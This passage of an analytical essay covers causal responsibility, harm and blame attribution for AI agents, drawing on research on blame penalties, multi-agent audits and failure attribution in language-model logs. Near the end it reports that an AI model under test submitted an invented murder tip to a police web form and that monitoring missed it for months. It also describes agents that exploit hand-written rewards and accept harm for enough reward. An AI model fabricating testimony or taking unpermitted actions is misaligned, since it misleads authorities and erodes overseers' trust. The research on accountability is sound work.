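The blame score measures how much the agent hastened the cause, which here is its own decision to camp unsafely, not how much sooner the forest burned. A score of 0.989 therefore mainly reflects that the agent chooses its own campsite. The drop to 0.741 is also odd as a judgment of blame. If attempts often fail, the expected wait for an unsafe campfire is longer and the score is lower, but any fire that results is just as much the agent's doing.

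A programmer who knows enough to write this causal model could get the same behaviour by subtracting 11 points for camping unsafely. Herlau accepts that other changes to the reward would work, but argues that the change should follow from a causal analysis. Such an analysis would be useful if one model covered many situations that nobody had thought to list, but this cannot be tested in a forest with two campsites.

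Herlau collected no human ratings either. The judgment that Albert is to blame comes from the philosophical literature. People may well agree with it, but they held a carpenter less responsible when others would have stepped in, and they might blame Albert less too because he is completely replaceable.

### Keeping one's hands clean

The main objection to such constraints is that an agent can satisfy them while allowing harm it did not cause. Suppose Albert could call the police about the pyromaniac but would lose 1 point for doing so. Under Herlau's principle, he is not to blame for a fire he did not cause, so he has no reason to call.

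Herlau's formula would in fact give him one, because it compares his choice with the one that would have delayed the event longest. If a call would delay the pyromaniac's fire from 10 steps to 100, not calling has a blame score of 0.9. But the agent would then have to prevent every harm it could delay, a problem with any rule that treats omissions exactly like actions. The simulation contained no telephone, so the results do not test this case.

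Narrower penalties are more open to the objection. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent on a bridge that lost reward only when it directly broke the rule against pushing people off. It earned a separate reward when there were no longer any people in the water. The paper warns that agents can exploit hand-written rewards like these, and suggests learning the reward from human feedback instead. That would bring back the problem of which human judgments to copy.

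Beckers shows that an agent trying to keep its hands clean can even have a reason to make harm certain. Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. S₁ and S₂ are 1 if the switches are on, D₁, D₂ and D₃ are 1 if the three detonators work, and B is 1 if the bomb explodes:

- D₁ = S₁ ∧ ¬S₂
- D₂ = S₂ ∧ ¬S₁
- D₃ = S₁
- B = D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ D₃

The bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin controls S₂ and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on S₁. If he turns on S₂, the bomb is certain to explode, but he causes the explosion only if S₁ is off, because D₃ sets off the bomb if S₁ is on. If he leaves S₂ off, the bomb explodes only if S₁ is on. Leaving S₂ off then counts as a cause, because it allows both D₁ and D₃ to work.

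| Second assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn S₂ on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave S₂ off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A rule to minimise the chance of causing an explosion would tell him to turn the switch on. Beckers therefore puts the outcome first. An agent who caused an outcome is responsible for it if, by the agent's own beliefs, some alternative would have done one of two things:

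- made the outcome less likely, or
- left it equally likely, but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Beckers uses counterfactual NESS as the definition of cause here, but the modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same figures for the bomb. Leaving the switch off would have lowered the chance of an explosion from 1 to 0.6, so the assassin is responsible if he turns it on and causes an explosion. Albert cannot lower the chance of a fire, so the second condition applies to him. Camping safely would have made him less likely to cause the fire, so he is responsible if he camps unsafely. The second condition also makes two assassins responsible when each is certain that the other will shoot, although the degree of blameworthiness assigns them no blame.

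To turn this into a number, Beckers first finds the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, choosing the one least likely to cause it if there is a tie. For an agent who meets the definition, the degree of responsibility is then

(increase in the chance of the outcome) + α × (increase in the chance of causing it)

where both increases are relative to that alternative, and the second counts as 0 if it is negative. The assassin at the switch scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Albert scores α, because he adds nothing to the chance of a fire but goes from certainly not causing it to certainly causing it. Beckers gives no value for α. With a penalty of 100, it must be above 0.1 to stop Albert from camping unsafely. If it is above 0.4, Albert scores worse than an assassin who made an uncertain explosion certain.

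Some evidence from human judgments supports the general form of this measure. Beckers cites a 2021 study by Kirfel and Lagnado, which found that when either of two actions was enough for an outcome, people held an agent who did something typical more responsible than one who did something unusual. The measure ranks them in the same order. If one assassin always shoots and his partner almost never does, the first has good reason to think that the death depends on him, while the partner expects the victim to die anyway.

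### Planning to avoid responsibility

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, have an agent check a whole plan before starting on it. The agent asks whether there is any way the others might act that would leave it responsible for a bad outcome. The three kinds of responsibility they define treat clean hands differently:

- Active: the agent's actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, although the outcome was avoidable at the start.
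- Passive: the agent could have prevented the outcome if everyone else had acted as they did.
- Contributive: the agent belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the group's actions would not have guaranteed it without the agent.

The third kind, contributive responsibility, covers overdetermination. If three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, all three are contributively responsible, but none of them is actively or passively responsible.

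Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan that it can be sure will avoid active responsibility, provided the definition takes account of what the agent knows. They suggest that this could help create provably safe agents. In their own example, however, avoiding active responsibility provides very little safety. Two self-driving vehicles approach a junction, and each can move or wait. If both move at once, they collide. A vehicle that drives straight on is never actively responsible for a collision, because the other one could have waited.

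Passive responsibility is a much stronger constraint. If every agent follows a plan that cannot make it passively responsible for missing a shared goal, the group achieves the goal whenever that is possible, even without communicating. But such plans may not exist, or may be useless. At the junction, the first vehicle does not know whether the second has already crossed, and in the model the second could be following any plan. Any plan that includes moving could therefore end in a collision that waiting would have prevented. A vehicle can be sure of avoiding passive responsibility for a collision only by waiting for ever, which makes it actively responsible for never getting across.

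Parker and colleagues leave to future work two additions that would help. A vehicle that used probabilities could ignore collisions that are possible but very unlikely. If it could also compare plans on several outcomes at once, it could weigh a small risk of collision against the certainty of never crossing.

### A price on responsibility

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) includes probabilities and lets agents trade responsibility against reward. It extends a logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can achieve, so that formulas can also express an agent's expected reward or degree of responsibility.

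Their example is another junction, this time in snow. If a car brakes, the first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. The cars crash if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes, so a crash is certain. To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash when only some of the cars keep to what they did and the rest do their best to prevent it:

- Both keep to not braking: 1
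- Only the first does: 0.6
- Only the second does: 0.2
- Neither does: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Each car's responsibility is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution across the two orders in which the cars can be added. For the first car, this is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.64. For the second, it is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, or 0.24. The first car is more responsible because its better brakes gave it more power to prevent the crash. The two values add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided together. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total in this way.

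An agent then chooses what to do by maximising

expected reward − λ × responsibility

where λ is the price of responsibility. Mu and Najib work out an example with λ = 10, in which the cars settle on braking with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. These figures are unreliable, because the formula behind them gives a crash probability of 0 when neither car brakes, although the same paper earlier gives 1.

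If we redo the example with their payoffs, the first car gets 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, and loses 3 in a crash. It does best to brake every time. The second car gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking, and loses 1 in a crash. Not braking gains it 2 points and raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2. Its responsibility is then 0.08, and the penalty at λ = 10 is only 0.8 points, so it never brakes. It would start braking only if λ were above 24.

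An agent will therefore accept a penalty for responsibility if the reward is high enough. Herlau's camper would also burn down the forest if the unsafe site were worth about 110 points. To prohibit an action, a developer has to rule it out or set the penalty above anything the agent could gain.

### Penalising harm instead of blame

Beckers's condition applies to one outcome at a time, and outcomes can conflict. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Under the condition, the hospital is responsible for his death if it kills him and for the five patients' deaths if it does not. A definition of harm can distinguish these cases by adding a standard for what each person was entitled to expect.

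Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, call this standard the default utility. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up with an outcome worse than the default.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has its modified Halpern–Pearl meaning, so an agent can cause a harm even if something else would otherwise have caused it. If the model records which fire burned the forest, Albert's unsafe campfire counts as harming the forest's owner, even though the pyromaniac was on the way.

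The default can express expectations that the equations leave out. Not tipping a waiter is a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. In Billy's case, the default could be that everyone's health continues on its present course. Killing Billy would then harm him, while leaving him alone would harm nobody. Most people would want the agent to leave Billy alone, so it would be a mistake to completely abandon the distinction between causing harm and allowing it.

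A harder case for the definition is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, when the manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If we undo the steering but hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob is unhurt. The steering therefore caused his injury, and with a default utility of 1, it harmed him.

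A rule against all harm would leave this car with no permissible action, since steering into the fence harms Bob and doing nothing would harm him more. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm, which also requires that the outcome be no better than what the alternative would actually have led to. By this definition, steering into the fence does not strictly harm Bob, but doing nothing would have. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third action, and Bob is right that he could have avoided both crashes, then steering into the fence does strictly harm him. Whether the car broke the rule can therefore depend on which actions the modeller lists.

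In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm by how far the outcome falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. They compare their measure with the one in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), using the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive, but doctors prefer the first.

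Richens and colleagues use a default action, here no treatment, and count a patient as harmed if the patient would have done better under the default. Beckers and colleagues compare each option with all the others and take being cured as the default. The table also includes a figure for treating nobody, calculated the same way. Without treatment, half the patients die, and 92 per cent of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments, assuming the effects are independent.

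| Option | Recover | Harmed (Richens and colleagues) | Harmed (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Both measures agree with the doctors. But if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which is the clean-hands problem again. Beckers and colleagues object that this would make no treatment preferable to Treatment 2. That follows if the hospital only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues multiply harm by a weight that the user chooses and subtract it from expected benefit. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, treating nobody beats Treatment 2 only when the weight is above 3. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition is too permissive, because an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful.

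Matching a measure of harm to people's preferences can also make an agent more dangerous. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves that risk. Most people would rather have a driverless car that goes at the limit, but minimising expected harm favours the slower car. The measure matches people's preference only if it weights the risk of death far below its true probability, for example by treating it as 0. Beckers and colleagues leave policy-makers to decide when to copy such preferences, and call for empirical studies of the defaults people use.

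### Beyond toy problems

None of these constraints appears to have been tested outside small, invented problems. Parker and colleagues outline how to translate their definitions into a standard planning language, but leave a full implementation to future work. Mu and Najib prove how much memory their calculations need and report no experiments. Of the agents described here, only Herlau's camper and the one on the bridge were trained.

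A larger test would need an agent that can predict the effects of its own actions, and inaccurate predictions would make the penalty less reliable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an agent expects from a decision in terms of the agent's internal model. An agent with a poor model could therefore cause a lot of harm while expecting none.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) examines whether a learned causal model helps an agent foresee harm, such as damage that appears only a step or two after a database change. It uses artificial causal models so that the true consequence of every action is known. The paper withdraws a result from its first version, in which the causal model had learned an empty graph, one with no links between variables, in every run. An agent that relied on such a model to avoid blame would have concluded that its actions had no further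 effects, and so none it could be blamed for.

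## Finding which agent caused a failure

Unlike an agent choosing an action, an auditor does not have to predict the outcome. But a failed task may involve hundreds of actions by several agents, and each agent may have been responding to what another had just done, so changing one action in the causal model can change later ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the Halpern–Pearl definition to sequences of interdependent actions.

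Triantafyllou and colleagues model agents that act over a fixed number of time steps and each see only part of the situation. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent knows at that point. To turn the process into a structural causal model, they add a noise variable to every equation to represent the chance involved in that step. An auditor can then replace one action, keep the noise variables at their original values, and solve the equations to find how the episode would have gone.

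The record of an episode does not fully determine these equations. Suppose an agent can send a request to either of two servers, each of which fails half the time. It picks the first, and the request fails. If a network fault always stops both servers together, the second would have failed too, so the choice made no difference. If the servers take turns being offline, the second would have worked, and the choice was a but-for cause. Both models predict the same failure rate for each server, so logs that record one request at a time cannot be used to tell which model is correct. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a class of models that excludes some implausible alternatives.

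### An assassin with a second chance

In their first example, an assassin can reach the victim's water at two moments before dinner. His policy is to poison it at each opportunity unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first, and the victim dies. Let P₁ and P₂ be 1 if he adds poison at the first and second moments, and D be 1 if the victim dies:

- P₂ = ¬P₁
- D = P₁ ∨ P₂

If we set P₁ to 0, P₂ becomes 1 and the victim still dies. To save the victim under the plain but-for test, we have to set both variables to 0. The cause is then the strange pair of adding poison at the first moment (P₁ = 1) and not adding it at the second (P₂ = 0). The modified Halpern–Pearl definition lets us hold P₂ at its actual value of 0, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

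The degree of responsibility is less satisfactory here. For an agent with several actions, it is

m / k

where m is how many of the agent's own actions are in the cause, and k is the number of actions in the cause plus the number held fixed. If several causes qualify, the formula uses the one that gives the highest value. The assassin gets 1/2, for one action in the cause and one held fixed. If he had planned to poison the water only once, nothing would need holding fixed and he would get 1. The more determined assassin is therefore half as responsible. By the same arithmetic, an AI agent that would have retried a harmful command up to nine times would have a degree of only 1/10 when the first attempt succeeded.

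Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving an agent's own actions out of k when they are held fixed, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1 under either plan. Audits of AI agents need this correction because many agents retry automatically.

### A bodyguard whom the assassin is watching

In the second example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin sees which one he chooses and poisons the other. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

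The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water. Ranking worlds by normality removes the bodyguard's choice from the causes, but it also removes the assassin's action, because with the assassin watching, any world where the poison and antidote end up in the same glass is less normal than what happened.

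Their own definition begins with a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it, and otherwise it is only a circumstance. For the assassin with two chances, the set contains his actions at both moments, but at the second he would have known that the water was clean, so only the first poisoning is a cause. For the watched bodyguard, the smallest set contains only the assassin's action.

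These verdicts rest on the intuitions of three researchers, and nobody has asked participants about them here. They still matter for an audit, because if an AI agent guards one of two databases and an attacker sees this and breaks into the other, the modified definition lists the agent among the causes of the break-in.

### Nineteen explanations for one draw

Even a short episode can have many causes. Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game between two teams of two, in which each player holds cards numbered 1 to 5. Each round has a prize card. Every player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. In one game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. All four players played the card equal to the prize in every round, so the game ended in a 0–0 draw.

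The definition gives 19 explanations for why one team, with players A and B, failed to win. Each is a minimal set of changes that would have led to a win. A could have won the game for the team by playing a 1 or a 2 in the first round instead of the 5. B could have done so by playing a 1, a 2 or a 3, but only if one later action was also fixed.

Chockler and Halpern's formula calculates each player's responsibility from only the most favourable explanation. An alternative is to average over all 19 explanations, again leaving out the player's own actions that are held fixed. The two methods give opposite rankings when applied to the published list.

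| Method | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value from any one explanation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average over all 19 explanations | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A had the simplest way to win, while B had more ways to win. An auditor choosing which player to examine first has to decide whether simplicity or the number of ways matters, because the definition of cause does not settle this.

The choice of definition also has large effects. In 250 simulated games with four to eight cards per player, the modified definition often treated an action as part of a cause even though the player would have had different information when choosing it. In half the games with six cards each, this happened for at least 2 of the team's 12 actions. In the most affected games, correcting these errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method.

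### Dividing a team's losses

The operator of a team of agents that works all day may care more about its average performance than about a single failure. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines a team's loss as the average reward it would earn with the best possible policies minus the average reward it earns with its actual ones. The paper then compares ways of dividing this loss among the agents.

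For any group of agents, we can calculate how much the team would gain if the group switched to its best policies while everyone else kept their current ones. An agent's contribution to a group is how much this gain increases when the agent joins.

- The Shapley value, which Mu and Najib used for the cars in the snow, is the agent's average contribution over all the orders in which agents could join.
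- The Banzhaf index is the agent's average contribution over all possible groups of the other agents, with each group counted equally.

Shapley values always add up to the loss, but Banzhaf indices may add up to more, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call over-blaming. For example, suppose a report earns 1 point if at least two of three agents check it, and none of them does. For each agent, there are four possible groups of the other two, counting the empty group, and the agent makes the difference in the two groups that have exactly one member. Each agent's Banzhaf index is therefore 1/2, and the total is 1.5 for a loss of 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 each.

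The Shapley value has a different fault. It can raise an agent's blame when that agent switches to a policy that earns the team at least as much while the others keep theirs. Triantafyllou and colleagues want blame to be performance-monotonic, which rules this out. For example, a programmer agent can choose an ambitious design, which earns 10 points if a second agent tests it and 0 otherwise, or a safe design, which earns 2 points either way. The second agent never tests anything.

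| Measure | Ambitious design | Safe design |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 0 | 2 |
| Points lost, compared with the best policies | 10 | 8 |
| Programmer's Shapley value | 1 | 4 |
| Tester's Shapley value | 9 | 4 |

When the programmer sensibly switches to a safe design because its colleague never tests, the team earns more, but the programmer's blame quadruples. Its blame rises because the safe design also limits what the tester could have achieved by testing. A developer who subtracted this blame from the programmer's reward could teach it to keep producing ambitious designs that fail. The Banzhaf index has the same problem, because the two measures are identical for a team of two.

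A simpler method blames each agent for what it alone could have gained by changing its policy. This method is performance-monotonic, and when the programmer switches to the safe design, its blame falls from 2 to 0. But the tester's blame is then also 0, since testing a safe design gains nothing, so nobody is blamed for the 8 lost points. Another method assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have gained. With the three checkers, no agent could have gained anything alone, so none of them gets any blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a new method that is performance-monotonic and does not over-blame, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

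They also consider an auditor who does not know exactly how the agents behave. Their condition for this case is that an agent should not receive more blame merely because the auditor is uncertain. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty. This is a reason to be cautious about any audit that must divide the whole loss among the agents when the logs are incomplete.

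### What the calculations cost

Computing an exact Shapley value or Banzhaf index requires the gain for every possible group of agents. There are 1,024 groups for 10 agents and more than a million for 20, and computing each gain requires finding the best policies for that group.

The number of possibilities to check when searching for actual causes grows just as quickly. Triantafyllou and colleagues search by trying all the alternative actions. Two players with five cards each can play them in 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways, but with eight cards each the number is about 1.6 billion. They consider at most four actions at a time, partly because a longer explanation describes a world very different from the real one and is hard to understand. They also assume that the auditor knows every agent's policy and all the noise values, and acknowledge that practical use would require dropping both assumptions.

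Finding which agent caused a failure is even harder in a team of language models. Each action can be any piece of text, so an auditor cannot list all the alternatives, let alone try them.

### Reading the log of a failed task

One shortcut is to have a language model read the log and name the agent that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who are not the AC-Bench team, tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. Human annotators labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

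A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, so annotators had to imagine how the corrected run would have gone. If several steps qualified, they labeled the earliest. They settled doubtful cases by discussion. Like the majority answers in AC-Bench, a single agreed label does not show how much the annotators disagreed.

The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The language model was better at finding the agent when it was given the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when it went through the log step by step. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

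The definition of a decisive error applies the but-for test to one step at a time, with a rule for breaking ties. No step meets this definition when a failure is overdetermined, meaning that two or more errors were each enough to cause it. If one agent books a flight for the wrong day and another books a hotel in the wrong city, correcting either mistake alone would not fix the trip, so neither counts as a decisive error.

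### Running a step again

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) replaces the imagined correction with an experiment, rerunning a step and measuring how the outcome changes. Because language models can respond differently each time, a single rerun is weak evidence. Suppose an agent searched for the wrong date at step 12. An auditor could rerun the task from that point 20 times with the original search and 20 times with a corrected one. If 3 runs succeed with the original search and 15 with the corrected one, the wrong date lowered the chance of success by about 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 25 points. Testing each step of a 50-step log this way would take 2,000 partial reruns, which is a lot of computation but far less than an exhaustive search would need.

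The result is an average over many runs in which chance events can turn out differently, whereas the definition of an actual cause holds those events fixed as they happened. The wrong date might greatly reduce the chance of success in general and still not have caused this failure, for example if the booking site was offline all day. An auditor could handle that case by saving the state of the outside world and restoring it for each rerun. The language model's own random choices are harder to restore unless the system recorded them.

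For repairing a team, the average is arguably more useful because it predicts how much a fix would help next time. But blame depends on more than whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. If the agent searched for the wrong date because the user typed it, correcting that step would still have saved the trip, but few people would blame the agent. If a third agent had the job of checking all bookings and approved this one without looking, correcting its step would have saved the trip too. Under the rule that the earliest error counts, the decisive step would be the search, not the approval. People may well blame the checker instead, since they tend to blame the later agent in a chain more. A label for the decisive step is therefore a good guide to where things first went wrong, but only a first clue to who should be held responsible.

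### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", one of which was on the police department's site for unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The model gave no name or contact details and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026), but the page contained no description of the killer.

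The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Two days later, Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

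A small causal model can include the AI model, the test set-up and the late detection. Each variable is 1 for "yes":

- G: the instructions leave form submissions open.
- N: the test uses the live internet.
- M: the AI model submits an invented tip.
- T: the tip enters police records.
- L: Anthropic's monitoring misses the tip for months.
- U: the police remain unaware of the tip for months.

The equations are M = G, T = M ∧ N and U = T ∧ L. All six variables were 1. The degrees of responsibility are:

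| Event | For the tip in police records | For the police remaining unaware |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model submits the tip | 1 | 1 |
| The test uses the live internet | 1 | 1 |
| The instructions leave forms open | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring misses the tip | 0 | 1 |

The table shows that late detection did not cause the false tip but did keep the police unaware of it. It also shows that the tip depended on both the AI model and the set-up, so blaming the model does not rule out blaming the set-up.

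The third row is the least certain because the equation M = G assumes that the AI model would have obeyed a ban on submitting forms. That assumption is not safe, since Fortune reports a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If Claude Haiku 4.5 would have sent the tip despite a ban, the gap in its instructions has degree 0 for both outcomes. Anthropic could estimate the ban's effect by rerunning the test many times, with and without the ban, on an offline copy of the page.

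The worst risk was that detectives would follow a false lead in a murder case. That did not happen, so nobody has any degree of responsibility for it. The degree of blameworthiness can still be above 0, because before the tip was sent there was some chance that the spam filter would let it through.

The equations do not determine who had a duty to do what. Anthropic's failure to notice the tip counts as a cause only because the modeller included a variable for monitoring. A variable for whether the police checked their spam folder would have had the same form, since a check would also have revealed the tip. Most people would think that a company testing an agent on other people's websites has the stronger duty to watch it. The police also placed the duty on technology companies, saying that they "must take all appropriate steps" to stop their systems from sending false information to law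 enforcement. The relevant norm for the AI model is presumably a general one against inventing testimony, which applies whether or not its instructions mentioned forms.

What each agent foresaw also has to be supplied from outside these equations. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell what the AI model expected to happen to the tip. If it treated the page as a mock-up, its degree of blameworthiness would be close to 0 under its own beliefs, but high under the beliefs it should have had about a working police website. Anthropic knew that the pages were real. It may not have foreseen a murder tip in particular, but a large enough random sample of pages is likely to include some sensitive form. If 1 page in 1,000 had such a form, a test on 3,000 pages would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one. Participants in the bank experiments harshly judged a developer who had not tested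 its system properly, so people might not accept Anthropic's failure to expect this as much of an excuse.
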